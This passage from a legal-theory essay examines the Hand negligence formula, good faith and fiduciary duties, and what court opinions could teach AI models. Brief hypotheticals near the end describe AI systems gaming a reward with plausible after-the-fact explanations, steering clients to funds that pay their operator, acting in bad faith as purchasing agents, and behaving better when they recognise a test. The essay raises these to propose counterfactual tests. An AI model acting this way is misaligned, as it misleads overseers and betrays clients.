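A store that inspects hourly could switch to every half hour for an extra $9 a day, which would cut the daily chance of a fall by 0.00025. Leaving out the extra inspections is negligent if a fall costs more than $36,000, because they would then prevent more than $9 of expected harm a day. They would prevent $7.50 a day if a fall costs $30,000, so leaving them out is not negligent, but $12.50 a day if a fall costs $50,000, so leaving them out is.

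The shopper's lawyer chooses which missing precaution to complain about, and the choice can decide the case. Suppose a fall costs $50,000 and the lawyer argues that the store should have inspected every 15 minutes. Each day, that would have cost $27 more than hourly inspections and prevented only $18.75 of harm, so the store wins. If the lawyer instead argues for inspections every 30 minutes, the store loses for the same conduct.

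### Where the figures come from

The loss in the formula is the average cost of the falls a precaution would prevent, as someone could have estimated it beforehand, not the harm this particular shopper suffered. If nine falls in ten cost $2,000 and the tenth costs $400,000, the average is $41,800, so the extra half-hourly inspections prevent about $10.45 of harm a day and the store should carry them out. A manager who considered only the typical fall would put the benefit at 50 cents. A developer who estimated the loss from lawsuits would probably see mainly the expensive falls and might put the benefit at $100.

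Some of the loss in the Hand formula has no market price. A shopper with a ruined knee has medical bills and lost wages, but also pain, and a jury puts a figure on the pain after hearing from her. Estimates of the loss therefore depend partly on what earlier juries awarded or what insurers expected them to award. A developer who wants to replace the courts' judgements with a calculation would still need those judgements to estimate the loss.

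Scholars also disagree about how to define L and B, as Jaeger notes in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, a 2025 article on how laypeople judge negligence. They dispute whether L includes harm to the careless person as well as to others, and whether B covers only the defendant's costs or everybody's. If staff close an aisle to mop it, for example, the delay to other customers counts only if B covers everybody's costs.

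The probability of a fall is harder to observe than the cost of staff time. Cutting the daily chance of a fall by 0.00025 prevents about one fall every eleven years, too few for a single store to detect. A chain with a thousand similar stores would expect about 91 fewer falls a year and could measure the difference by trying both routines. Judges and jurors rarely have such data. They also know that an accident happened, and experiments have found that this knowledge affects how people judge the earlier precautions.

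Courts sometimes have figures to put into the formula. In a 1988 case about forged cheques, the Zapata Corporation argued that its bank should have examined the signature on every cheque instead of a small random sample. The federal appeals court for New England ruled for the bank, finding that examining every signature would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few, if any, additional forgeries. The cost of checking and the losses from forgery were both sums of money in a bank's accounts, which is seldom true of the harm from an injury.

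### The argument that negligence is a cost-benefit test

Richard Posner, who later wrote the *Peterson* opinion about the spilled shaving lotion, argued in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972) that the basic structure of negligence law broadly supports an economic theory. On this view, the law requires only the precautions that are worth their cost. *Peterson* reads like an application of the formula without numbers, since Posner weighed the cost of patrols against the risk of a fall in a busy store. Hamilton's list of circumstances in *Cruz* includes both considerations.

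The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that restates the law for courts to consult, gave the idea considerable support in 2010. Its Third Restatement of Torts lists three primary factors in deciding whether someone lacked reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. These are Hand's three variables. But the Restatement calls them "primary" and refers to reasonable care under all the circumstances, which leaves room for other factors. Kenneth Simons, a torts scholar, argued that the balancing in a draft of the Restatement could include fairness as well as efficiency.

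Supporters of the formula think jurors can apply it without doing arithmetic. Posner and the economist William Landes argued that people can apply economic principles intuitively, without knowing it. Jurors who think that a precaution would have been cheap and the danger serious are weighing B against PL, even if they could not put a figure on either. As a judge in 1987, Posner explained that the formula matters more for analysis than in practice because the parties don't usually give the jury the information needed to fill it in.

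### The argument that it is something more

One objection is that judges seldom calculate anything. Hand wrote in 1949 that it is often impossible to put a number on any of the three factors. Gary Schwartz studied the nineteenth-century accident opinions of New Hampshire and California and found no case in which the expense of a precaution was enough to excuse a defendant for omitting it. Posner's point about missing information explains the lack of arithmetic but not Schwartz's finding, since a judge who balanced costs intuitively should sometimes have found a precaution too expensive.

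Judges don't tell jurors to balance costs either. They ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's position and give no further direction, according to Hall's *Demystifying the Enigma* (2022). Jaeger, citing Patrick Kelley and Laurel Wendt's 2002 survey of standard jury instructions, describes the guidance that jurors typically get as minimal and open-ended. Benjamin Zipursky, a leading critic of the economic view, concluded that there is no evidence that jurors understand ordinary care in terms of the formula. The wording of the instructions alone cannot refute the economic view, because a prudent person might be someone who weighs costs against risks.

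A deeper objection is that the formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. A shopper may sensibly save $9 by running a $7.50 risk of her own, but when a store skips a $9 inspection, the store saves the money and the shopper runs the risk. Under the formula, nobody has to spend $500 to spare a stranger a $499 loss. Richard Wright, drawing on Immanuel Kant's principle that people must not be used merely as means, argues that it is wrong to expose others to significant risks they have not accepted, however much one gains by it.

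A defender of the formula can reply that shoppers pay for inspections through grocery prices and would not want to pay $9 to avoid $7.50 of harm. This argument is weaker for someone who gets nothing from the activity.

In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for a cricket club after a ball hit Miss Stone in the road near her home. An exceptional stroke had sent the ball about a hundred yards, over a fence whose top was seventeen feet above the pitch, and the court ruled for the club because the chance of such an accident was so small. Lord Reid considered how likely an injury was and how serious it might be, but thought it would be wrong to consider how difficult it would have been to prevent. In his view, if the club could not play there without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. He would have compared the right-hand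 side of Hand's inequality with a fixed threshold instead of with B.

Nobody has said where that threshold lies, and whether the risk is significant depends on how many people one counts. If 2,000 people a day visit the store that inspects hourly, and each has a one in four million chance of falling, the risk to each visitor seems insignificant. But the store can expect a fall every five and a half years, and a chain of a thousand such stores can expect one every two days.

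In a later British case, from 1967, judges considered cost again, accepting that a defendant might be negligent for ignoring a real but small risk that was easy to eliminate. Other writers inspired by Kant allow a defendant to leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Both positions differ from Hand's formula, but a developer could write either of them as an inequality too. Critics therefore can't refute the idea of a single calculation just by showing that the law weighs the three variables unequally.

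Custom and statutes are better evidence for that, because the formula has no term for what other people do or for what a legislature has required. Hand thought the harbour's custom might determine whether a bargee could leave at night. But custom does not always decide the matter. An 1843 case he cited held a schooner liable for being left unattended, even though that was the custom in the harbour. Statutes can have a stronger effect. In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the legislature was trying to prevent that kind of accident, however burdensome compliance would have been.

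Supporters of the Hand formula can treat custom and statutes as shortcuts to its calculation. If most stores inspect every half hour, that is some evidence that half-hourly inspections are worth their cost, and a statute may record the legislature's estimate of costs and risks. This defends the theory but makes it harder to test, because almost any verdict is consistent with a calculation that nobody wrote down and whose inputs can include whatever jurors found persuasive.

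### Experiments on jurors

Stephen Gilles observed that the dispute depends partly on what jurors in fact do when a judge tells them only to apply the reasonable person standard. Researchers can also give people the missing figures and see whether they follow the formula.

Early experiments could not settle whether people balance the cost of a precaution against the danger or simply react to the danger, because they gave participants incomplete figures. In 1967 Edward Green asked 192 people about a child who fell into a neighbour's swimming pool. They were less likely to hold the owner liable if the fence was six feet high instead of three. With the low fence, the number of young children living nearby also affected their answers. Green did not tell them what a higher fence would cost, so their answers fit either explanation.

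Jaeger gave participants all three figures in five experiments with 1,046 American adults. Each participant read one short case and rated the defendant's negligence from 1 to 8. In the first experiment, a farmer chose a cheaper farming method that could cause a landslide, and a landslide destroyed a neighbour's barn. The safer method would have cost either $6 or $100,000 more. The chance of a landslide was either 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth either $4,000 or $400,000.

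Jaeger chose the figures so that the low cost was always less than the expected loss and the high cost was always more. If people followed the formula, their ratings should therefore have changed with the cost, but not with the probability or the value of the barn. The table shows which of these three factors had a statistically significant effect.

| Experiment | Cost of precaution | Probability | Size of loss |
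|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cricket ball hits a person in a park, individual defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, company defendant | No | Yes | No |
| Landslide, with cost and probability varied by the same ratio | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Same, with the calculation done for participants | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately |

Participants responded to costs in four of the five experiments, as the economic view predicts. But in all five they judged defendants more harshly when harm was more likely, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. In the last experiment, participants read which method cost-benefit analysis favoured, and the higher probability still raised the average rating from 5.1 to 6.1. People who relied on the probability only to avoid the arithmetic would have had no reason to do so there.

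Some answers differed greatly from what the formula implies. About 44% of participants called the farmer negligent for not spending $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. In the cricket case with an individual defendant, 69% found him negligent for not spending $14,400 on netting to avoid a 1% chance of a $600 injury, an expected loss of $6. The formula would excuse him, and so would a Kantian who thinks that small risks are acceptable. Together, the cost of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss never explained more than about 21% of the variation in ratings.

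These results call for caution. The participants read a page of text online and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to agree with one another. In every case the defendant knew the figures and went ahead anyway, and other research has found that jurors are harsher on people who knew about a high risk. The low costs were also extreme, at $4 or $6 in the first three experiments, so participants may simply have thought anyone should take such a cheap precaution. Jaeger therefore treats the measured effect of cost as an upper limit on how far people followed the formula.

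The results also don't prove that people reason like Kant. Psychologists have found that most people would rather face a 45% chance of losing $6,000 than a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is the same. Jurors may give probability extra weight because of this general habit rather than any principle about other people's freedom.

Custom may affect people's judgements of reasonable care more than cost does. Jaeger (2021) gave 210 people varied cases with full figures and told them what percentage of people would have taken the missing precaution. That percentage affected their judgements, but whether the precaution was worth its cost did not. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia et al., 2025) raises the possibility that the wording of the jury instructions influenced this result. Shoham Choshen-Hillel and two colleagues published experiments in 2022 that gave no information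 about custom, and in these people were more likely to condemn conduct that was not worth its risks. The two findings are compatible if people use costs when they know nothing about what others do.

### Between the average and the ideal

The importance of custom bears on an older debate about who the reasonable person is. Statistical theories define the reasonable person by what people commonly do, and prescriptive theories by what people ought to do. The Hand formula is one account of what people ought to do. A difficulty for statistical theories is that common conduct can be careless, as when people drive too fast. Under a prescriptive theory, a court that demanded ideal conduct would find nearly everyone negligent.

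Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, proposed that reasonableness is a mixture of the average and the ideal, and tested this by asking more than 200 people for the average, ideal and reasonable quantities of various things in legal settings. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 weeks for the ideal and 10 weeks for a reasonable delay. For the time allowed to return a product, they were 4, 6 and 5 weeks. The reasonable quantity also fell between the average and the ideal for loan interest, lawyers' fees and the number of loud events at a football field near houses. The average and the ideal together predicted what people called reasonable better than either did alone.

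This suggests that if stores typically inspect for spills every hour and the formula's answer is every half hour, people might regard something like 40 or 45 minutes as reasonable. If other stores became more careful, the reasonable interval would shorten, even though the costs and risks in this store, and therefore the formula's answer, stayed the same.

The questions were about amounts, not about whether someone who caused an accident had been careless, so the findings support the mixed theory of negligence only indirectly. They also depend on people's beliefs about what is average, which may be wrong. Patel and colleagues later put Tobia's questions to language models. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) reviews the research since his first study and concludes that it counts against both the idea that ordinary people judge reasonableness by an intuitive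 cost-benefit analysis and the idea that they apply a demanding moral test.

These studies are about laypeople, but judges write the opinions that developers would train on. American law students learn the Hand formula in their first year, so judges may stay closer to it than jurors do. Jaeger suggests this but does not test it. Even a judge who believes in the formula has to consider what a reasonable jury could find when ruling on summary judgment. A developer who trains on both jury verdicts and judges' own findings may be combining two standards.

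### What follows for training

If the formula were all there was to reasonable care, a developer could program it in one line. The main task would be estimating its three inputs. Court opinions seldom contain figures, so a store's incident reports, wage rates and insurer's claims records would be more useful sources. The opinions would mainly provide losses for L and some cases for checking the results.

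This would also weaken Nay's argument as it applies to negligence, because the formula is nearly a fixed rule yet extends to new situations without precedent.

For example, the formula would give an answer for the supermarket whose software detects a spill while both employees are serving customers. If calling one away costs $2, the chance of a fall before the next patrol is one in 50,000, and a fall costs $41,800 on average, the expected harm is about 84 cents, so the spill can wait. Jurors might well disagree, since the system had detected the spill and chose to leave it. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risk, found that mock jurors were willing to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish, against companies that had weighed the risks and made an efficient choice. An AI system that recorded its calculations would create the kind of evidence those jurors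 were willing to punish.

If the formula is only part of the standard, a model could learn the rest from court decisions, including how much more weight courts give to probability than to severity, when custom excuses a store, and whether courts expect more from a company than from an individual. A developer could use the formula as one input and train the model on decisions as well.

Whether a model should learn these departures is a separate question. Jaeger argues that because the law leaves jurors to decide what reasonable care is, a gap between their views and the formula counts against the formula. Someone who thinks negligence law is meant to keep the total cost of accidents low would say that the jurors are mistaken and that a model trained on their verdicts would learn their mistake. Experiments on jurors can show whether the gap exists, but they can't resolve this disagreement.

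### A test of the formula

One test would use real decisions. Experts would read neutral descriptions of the facts, without the outcomes, and estimate B, P and L for each case. The developer would then fit a model of the odds that the court found negligence:

log(odds of negligence) = a + b log P + c log L − d log B.

If the formula is the whole standard, b, c and d should be equal, and a should be zero because the odds are even when B equals P × L. Predictions on held-out cases should not improve with added facts about custom, statutes or the type of defendant, or with a language model given the full description of the facts. The labels would have to come from verdicts and from judges' findings after trial, since most pretrial rulings decide a different question.

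The result would be hard to interpret, however. If courts follow the formula, the parties will tend to settle the clear cases, leaving for trial those where B is close to P × L. Random errors in the experts' estimates of an input also usually shrink its measured weight. Probabilities are harder to estimate than staff costs, so the model could find that b is smaller than d even if every court applied the formula perfectly.

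Invented cases avoid both problems because their author sets the figures. Suppose extra inspections cost $9 a day in two versions of a spill case. In the first, they cut the daily chance of a fall by 0.00025, and a fall costs $40,000. In the second, they cut it by 0.0025, and a fall costs $4,000. The inspections prevent $10 of expected harm a day in both versions, so the formula gives the same answer, but jurors like Jaeger's would probably judge the store more harshly in the second. Another pair of cases could use identical figures and vary only whether neighbouring stores do the extra inspections.

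Researchers would do best to ask experienced trial judges when predicting findings in trials without a jury, and mock juries that deliberate when predicting verdicts. If 50% of respondents found negligence in one version and 60% in the other, the researchers would need nearly 400 answers to each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

If people's answers differed between the versions, they would be using something the formula lacks, but published opinions might not convey it. To test whether opinions do, the developer would give the same pairs to a language model before and after training it on them. If training moved the model's answers in the same direction as the judges', the opinions would have taught it part of the standard that the formula leaves out. If the judges' answers differed between the versions and the trained model's did not, the developer would do better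 to train on the judges' answers directly.

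## Good faith and fiduciary duty

The Hand formula doesn't account for whose interests a person was serving. That question hardly matters when a store leaves a spill on the floor, but it decides many disputes about contracts and about people who manage other people's money. A party to a contract may pursue its own interests as long as it acts in good faith, while a fiduciary must put someone else's interests first. In both kinds of case, courts often ask why people acted as they did, and they sometimes excuse carelessness that would make a shopkeeper liable.

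### Two theories of good faith

American law imposes a duty of good faith on the parties to every contract, but scholars disagree about what it means. *Good Faith Revisited* (Summers, 2009) defends a view Summers first published in 1968, that the phrase has no general meaning and only rules out many unrelated forms of bad faith. The American Law Institute adopted the idea in its 1981 restatement of contract law, where the official comment describes bad faith as conduct that violates "community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness".

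On this view a judge only has to identify bad conduct and give a reason. Summers takes an example from the Restatement in which someone agrees to do a job for whatever pay the client decides, in the client's "sole judgment", is reasonable. Once the work is done, the client refuses to name a figure. The refusal is bad faith, and a court will set the pay.

Critics, including the contracts scholar Steven Burton, objected that this gives people too little guidance. Summers replied that a court's reasons for condemning one act also apply to similar acts later, and that anyone who prefers a positive statement can work one out from the negative one. In the example, the positive statement is that the client must judge reasonably what the work is worth. He also saw little conflict among the decided cases and thought outcomes were often quite predictable, but this was his impression and he had not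 counted the cases.

In *Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform*, first published in 1980, Burton (1995) argued that people give up certain opportunities when they make a contract. In his view, they act in bad faith if they use discretion under the contract to take those opportunities back.

### A flour contract

Suppose a bakery agrees to buy all the flour it needs for a year from one mill at $500 a tonne. The contract leaves the quantity to the bakery, which normally orders 20 tonnes a month. In spring the market price falls to $400, and the bakery orders nothing.

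If the bakery is buying its 20 tonnes from a cheaper mill, it saves $2,000 a month by taking back the opportunity to shop around, which it had given up. Burton would call that bad faith. If a fire has destroyed the ovens, the bakery has taken nothing back, so Burton would not call it bad faith. Summers would probably agree in both cases, since courts can easily condemn a buyer who evades the bargain and have no reason to condemn one whose ovens burned down.

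The theories can give different answers when the bakery behaves badly without recapturing anything it gave up. Suppose its customers are leaving and it decides in March to close in June. It tells the mill that orders will continue, and the mill buys extra wheat. The bakery never gave up the option of closing a failing business, so it seems to pass Burton's test, but under Summers's approach a court can treat the lie itself as bad faith.

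The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other commercial dealings that American states have adopted, supports Summers here. Its general definition of good faith used to require only honesty. The 2001 revision added "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", which a court can check against trade practice without knowing what anyone was thinking.

A developer who turns good-faith cases into training examples has to include the contract. According to the official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, good faith is not a separate duty of fairness, so a party breaches it only in performing or enforcing a specific obligation. Whether a bakery acted in bad faith by ordering no flour depends on what it promised and why it stopped ordering. By contrast, a store owes shoppers reasonable care even without a contract.

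If Summers is right, a "good faith" label also contains less information than a "bad faith" label, which identifies something a party must not do. "Good faith" means only that the court did not find the kind of bad faith the other side alleged. The meaning of a ruling also depends on the country. England has no broad doctrine of good faith in contract, according to *The Basis of Contractual Duties of Good Faith*, so an English ruling for a party that behaved badly may show only that the party owed no such duty.

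### Loyalty and care

Fiduciaries owe duties of loyalty and care. In *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law*, Eisenberg (2004) applies the duty of loyalty to matters in which the director or officer had a personal interest, and the duty of care to all others.

*Guth v. Loft* (1939) is a classic case on the duty of loyalty. Charles Guth was president of Loft, a company that sold candy and soft drinks. When he got the chance to acquire Pepsi-Cola's formula and trademark, he took it for himself and used Loft's money, facilities and staff to build the business. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the opportunity belonged to Loft and made him give up his Pepsi shares, regardless of how competently he had managed either company.

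Eisenberg's main example of a care case is the sale of Technicolor, a film-processing company. An investment bank had told Technicolor's chief executive that an offer of $20 to $22 a share was worth pursuing, that $25 might be feasible, and that he should consider other buyers. Six days later he agreed to sell at $23, and two days after that the board approved the deal. Most directors knew little or nothing about a sale until they arrived at the meeting. In 1993 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the board had not made an informed decision, so the directors had to prove that the price was entirely fair. The trial judge later found that it was, and the directors won.

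Duties also vary with the person's position. Lyman Johnson points out in *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that directors breach their duty of care only through gross negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness. Controlling shareholders owe a duty of care only in narrow circumstances, such as when they sell control to a buyer who may loot the company. The standard for officers was unsettled when he wrote, and it may be ordinary negligence, as it is for agents generally.

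Most of the decisions concern directors. An AI financial adviser acting for one client is closer to an agent than to a director, so a model trained mainly on directors' cases would learn too low a standard of care.

### How courts review directors' decisions

Eisenberg's *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (1993) argues that the two standards differ in corporate law. A standard of conduct describes how someone should act, and a standard of review is the test a court applies when it decides whether to hold that person liable. The two are the same for drivers, because drivers should drive carefully and courts ask whether they did.

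Under the American Law Institute's principles of corporate governance, directors must use the care of an ordinarily prudent person. But if directors actually made a decision, informed themselves reasonably, acted in good faith and had no financial interest in it, courts apply the business judgment rule to its substance and ask whether it was rational. Very few decisions fail that test. In a 1966 Pennsylvania case, managers failed it when they could not explain why they had spent their company's money on a plant they knew could not run at a profit.

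Eisenberg gives three reasons for this leniency:

- Shareholders benefit from some risky decisions. Suppose a company can invest $1 million in a project with a 75% chance of gaining $2 million and a 25% chance of losing the investment, for an average gain of $1.25 million. A safer project has a 90% chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise returns the money, for an average gain of $900,000. Directors who feared a lawsuit after a loss would choose the safer one.
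- Outside directors of large companies earned about $40,000 to $50,000 a year when he wrote, and an unreasonable decision could have cost them millions.
- People who know that a decision turned out badly tend to think it was a bad decision. In one experiment, 112 anaesthetists reviewed files in which only the outcome varied. Describing a patient's injury as permanent instead of temporary shifted their judgements of the care by 30 percent.

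The third reason also applies to negligence cases, but no such rule limits the effect there. Directors' cases may therefore contain less hindsight, but they also contain less information about whether the decision was good.

Suppose shareholders sue 100 boards, of which 50 were careful, 40 were ordinarily negligent and 10 were grossly negligent. If courts apply the lenient test without error, 90 boards win. A developer who labels every winner "careful" mislabels 40 of the 90. Collecting 1,000 more opinions would not help, because the developer would mislabel the same proportion of winners.

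Opinions also leave out bad decisions that were too cautious because, as Eisenberg notes, nobody sues directors for taking too little risk. A model might see many failed gambles and almost no boards that harmed shareholders by being timid.

Velasco, in *The Role of Aspiration in Corporate Fiduciary Duties*, observes that judges often describe the demanding standard of conduct but have to decide by the more forgiving standard of review. Steinberg (2023) goes further and argues that courts have diluted the duties so much that they should stop calling them fiduciary. A model trained on full opinions would therefore be trained on statements that directors owe the "utmost" care and loyalty, alongside rulings for directors who fell far short of that standard.

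Johnson thinks that Eisenberg exaggerated the gap between standards of conduct and standards of review. He argues that when a director takes a company's opportunity, as Guth did, the court asks whether he breached his duty, and that in care cases the business judgment rule protects only directors who met their duty of care. His point about loyalty is strong, and it makes loyalty labels more trustworthy than care labels. His point about care holds only if directors' whole duty of care is to avoid gross negligence. Eisenberg defines the duty as the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and on that definition the gap is real. Whichever is right, "no breach of care" in a Delaware director's case means that the director was not grossly negligent.

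### The Disney severance payment

The Walt Disney Company's board is the best-known example of careless but honest directors. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president, dismissed him after about 14 months, and paid him roughly $130 million under his employment agreement, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2006). Shareholders sued the directors.

The Disney directors won on every count after a 37-day trial, although the court said the board fell "significantly short of the best practices of ideal corporate governance" (Cadwalader, *The Disney Decision*, 2005). Chancellor William Chandler found that the directors who hired Ovitz had not acted in bad faith and had been at most ordinarily negligent, which does not breach a Delaware director's duty of care (Potter Anderson, 2006). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2006, describing the directors' decisions as "protected business judgments,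 made without any violations of fiduciary duty" (Morris James, *Disney Ruling Affirmed*, 2006).

A program like Nay's might record the action as "approved a costly employment contract after limited deliberation" and label it "positive". A model trained on that example would learn that a fiduciary should deliberate only briefly before approving a costly contract. An AI adviser that had learned this might put a client's savings into a fund after skimming a summary of its fees.

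Three labels would describe the decision better: the directors acted in good faith, they were not grossly negligent, and they did not follow good practice. The third would come from the judges' criticisms and from the best-practice advice that, according to Perkins Coie, the Supreme Court included in its opinion. Such remarks are mostly dicta, and Johnson doubts that a standard nobody can enforce is law at all. A developer who trains on these remarks gets better guidance on how to act, but loses some of the authority that attracted Nay to court decisions.

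Delaware also lets a company's charter waive damages for its directors' carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* notes that most large companies adopted such waivers after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a sale without informing themselves. Disney had a waiver too, although the court in *Disney* first found that the directors had met the ordinary duty of care.

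The table shows what usually happens when shareholders seek damages from Delaware directors.

| How the directors decided | Honest, with no personal stake | With a personal stake and no independent approval |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully | Directors win | Directors must prove the deal was fair |
| With ordinary negligence | Directors win | Directors must prove the deal was fair |
| With gross negligence | Directors must prove the deal was fair, unless a waiver protects them | Directors must prove the deal was fair |

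For a model trained only on who won, the first two rows are identical. If most companies in its data had waivers, the third row would look much the same, and the model could reasonably infer that care makes no difference.

### What the directors knew

Honesty is harder to label than a personal stake because nobody can observe it directly. The law firm Foley describes two kinds of bad faith that can make directors personally liable. One is intending to do harm. The other is consciously disregarding their responsibilities, which requires knowing that they were not doing their duty.

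The Delaware Supreme Court's *Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan* (2009) shows how much a finding of bad faith depends on what a court infers from directors' conduct. Lyondell's directors had sold the company for $13 billion in cash. The trial judge was troubled that they sold so quickly, without negotiating better terms or looking for other buyers. He thought one could infer from this "unexplained inaction" that they had consciously disregarded their duties, so he refused to end the case before trial. The Supreme Court reversed. According to Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules That Directors Did Not Breach Duty of Loyalty*, it found nothing in the record to support that inference. At worst, the directors had breached their duty of care, and the law firm Dorsey (2009) notes that a charter waiver covered such a breach.

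Both courts had the same evidence about what the directors did but disagreed about what it could show of their state of mind. A "no bad faith" label from this case would not mean that the directors ran the sale well. It might not even mean that their motives were known, since the shareholders had to produce evidence of bad faith and failed.

A model could still learn from such cases what courts accept as evidence of motive, such as an implausible explanation or a decision that makes no business sense. Eisenberg defends the rationality test partly because an irrational decision is strong indirect evidence that the directors were dishonest, conflicted or uninformed. This knowledge would be useful to a system that reviews other people's decisions.

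Using the same labels to reward a system's own conduct is riskier. The Pennsylvania managers lost partly because they had no explanation, and the Lyondell trial judge drew his inference from unexplained inaction. A system trained on those cases might learn to supply an explanation for whatever it did. Language models can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision, so the reward would improve the system's explanations without necessarily improving its decisions.

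Developers can rerun an AI system's decision under different conditions, which judges can't do with a director's decision. Suppose an AI adviser is choosing between two similar funds, one of which pays a commission to the company that operates the adviser. The developers can move the commission to the other fund and run the case again. If both times the adviser recommends the fund that pays the commission, it is favouring its operator, whatever reasons it gives.

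The same method works for Burton's theory of good faith. The developers could give an AI purchasing agent the flour contract and keep the bakery's needs at 20 tonnes a month. If the agent orders nothing when the market price is $400 and 60 tonnes to resell when it is $600, it uses its discretion over quantity to recapture the opportunities that both sides gave up by fixing the price.

These tests don't require anyone to decide whether an AI system has motives. But they can miss conflicts of interest that the developers didn't think to vary, and a system that recognized a test might behave better during it.

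### One score or several

The main argument for combining all these cases into a single score for acting properly is that some kinds of label are rare. Cohn (1983), in *Demise of the Director's Duty of Care*, noted that few suits against directors for carelessness succeed, and a developer using a single score could make up for the shortage with ordinary negligence cases. Rhee (2025), in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, argues that one fiduciary rule governs every type of firm, although the law states the duty of care and the concept of good faith differently for each. Since the traditional duty of loyalty is the same for all of them, a developer could reasonably pool loyalty cases from companies and partnerships, but pooling care cases would mix different tests.

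The flour contract shows the mistakes a single score could cause. An AI agent buying flour for the bakery owes loyalty to the bakery and good faith to the mill. If it tells the mill the highest price the bakery would pay, it helps the mill and betrays its client. A system might do this if it had learned from fiduciary cases to put the other person first, but had not learned whom it served. A system that had learned mainly from contract cases might bargain with its own client as if they were on opposite sides.

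A capable model could use the facts to tell these roles apart, so the confusion is not a conclusive objection. But a high score on one standard can offset a low score on another, as can also happen when developers add a legal score to the reward. Suppose an adviser can choose between two plans. The first scores 0.9 for care and 0.2 for loyalty, and the second scores 0.5 for each. A system that maximized the average would choose the first plan, which averages 0.55, even though it is disloyal. Courts don't let care offset disloyalty in this way, since careful research is no defence for a trustee who secretly profits from the investment. If the developer instead set a minimum of 0.4 on each standard, the system would reject the first plan.

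One model can produce the separate scores, so that what it learns about reading contracts or board minutes helps with all of them. Each case would then train only the scores for questions the court answered. *Guth* would train the loyalty score but not the care score, and the Disney case would train the scores for good faith and gross negligence. Nay's dataset would need new labels to train a model this way, because it gives an act a single mark whether the complaint was that the bank favoured its own funds or failed to monitor them.

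## Judges' reasons compared with bare outcomes

An outcome is a court's answer, for example that no reasonable jury could find a store careless. Separate scores for loyalty, care and good faith still record only outcomes. Most of an opinion explains the judge's reasons, which are the facts that mattered, what the law is meant to achieve, and how the case compares with earlier ones. Developers can train on these reasons too.

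Predicted outcomes are easy to score because each one either matches the court's decision or doesn't. A model trained on enough outcomes can also pick up patterns that no judge has put into words. Explanations are harder to score because two good explanations of the same ruling may have hardly a sentence in common. But judges' reasons can teach a model which facts should change its answer.

### Two ten-minute spills

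Suppose a developer has the facts and outcomes of *Peterson* and *Reid*, but not the reasons.

| | *Peterson* | *Reid* |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Wal-Mart | Kohl's |
| Spill | Shaving lotion | Milkshake |
| Shopper | Man | Woman |
| Customers | Many | Few |
| Evidence about staff | Constant patrols, according to the store | A manager had walked past and seen nothing |
| Could a jury find the store careless? | Yes | No |

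Any of these differences could explain the results. A language model's training data includes enough about shops for it to predict that the number of customers probably matters more than the kind of spill. But the outcomes don't show whether Kohl's won because the store was quiet or because the manager had checked the aisle, and the right advice for a quiet store that never inspects its floors depends on which reason decided the case.

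Judge Bauer mentions both facts in his reasons but doesn't settle whether either would have been enough alone. Judge Hamilton's opinion in *Cruz* helps answer that, because he treated the manager's inspection as the fact that set *Reid* apart.

By a rough calculation, one sentence listing the relevant facts conveys as much information as the outcomes of at least ten cases. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts about a spill in a store, and any combination of them might be the ones that matter. That gives 1,024 possible combinations, and an outcome with two possible values can at best halve them. A developer who had only outcomes would therefore need at least ten cases to find the right combination, even if the cases were ideally varied and the courts perfectly consistent. The number would be far higher in practice because real facts are correlated, as when big stores are also busy ones.

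Reasons can also indicate what would have changed the result. A developer could use Hamilton's comparison to write two examples with the same smoothie and the same 28 minutes of video, except that in one a manager checks the floor ten minutes before the fall and finds it clean. The examples would have opposite answers, and a model trained on both would learn that the inspection made the difference. Outcomes supply such pairs only when two nearly identical accidents happen to reach court. The developer should mark the invented example as an inference, because no court decided it and it has less authority than a holding.

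### What reasons add to the text of a rule

Florida's statute on spills uses the words "such a length of time". A model trained on the statute alone could repeat the phrase but could not determine whether it meant five minutes or fifty.

Opinions fill the gap partly by explaining what a legal requirement is for. In *Peterson*, Posner tied the need for patrols to the number of people who might cause a spill or slip on one. A model that had learned this could reason about a shop with no staff, even though no spill case describes one. Opinions also show how judges weigh conflicting considerations, such as the spill's short time on the floor and the heavy traffic in *Peterson*.

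Judges explain exceptions too. Cardozo did not always require drivers to get out and look for trains, because the danger could change by the time they finished. The same reason covers other precautions that take too long in this way. Judges also compare cases with one another, which shows a model which similarities matter. A one-line summary of a holding, like those in CaseHOLD, leaves out most of this.

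Full opinions also contain material that developers would not want a model to learn as law. Judges set out the losing side's arguments, sometimes persuasively, before rejecting them. Dissenting judges argue for the opposite result, so a dissent is better treated as evidence that the judges disagreed. Developers who train on judges' reasons have to label who is making each argument and whether the court accepted it.

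### Measuring what precedents contribute

Legal scholars have long disagreed about which part of an earlier case binds later courts. Lord Halsbury, an English judge, held in 1907 that the judge's reasoning binds them. Arthur Goodhart objected in 1930 that many decisions contain little or no reasoning, so the binding part must be the facts together with the outcome. If Goodhart was right, a developer could leave the reasons out of the training data and lose little.

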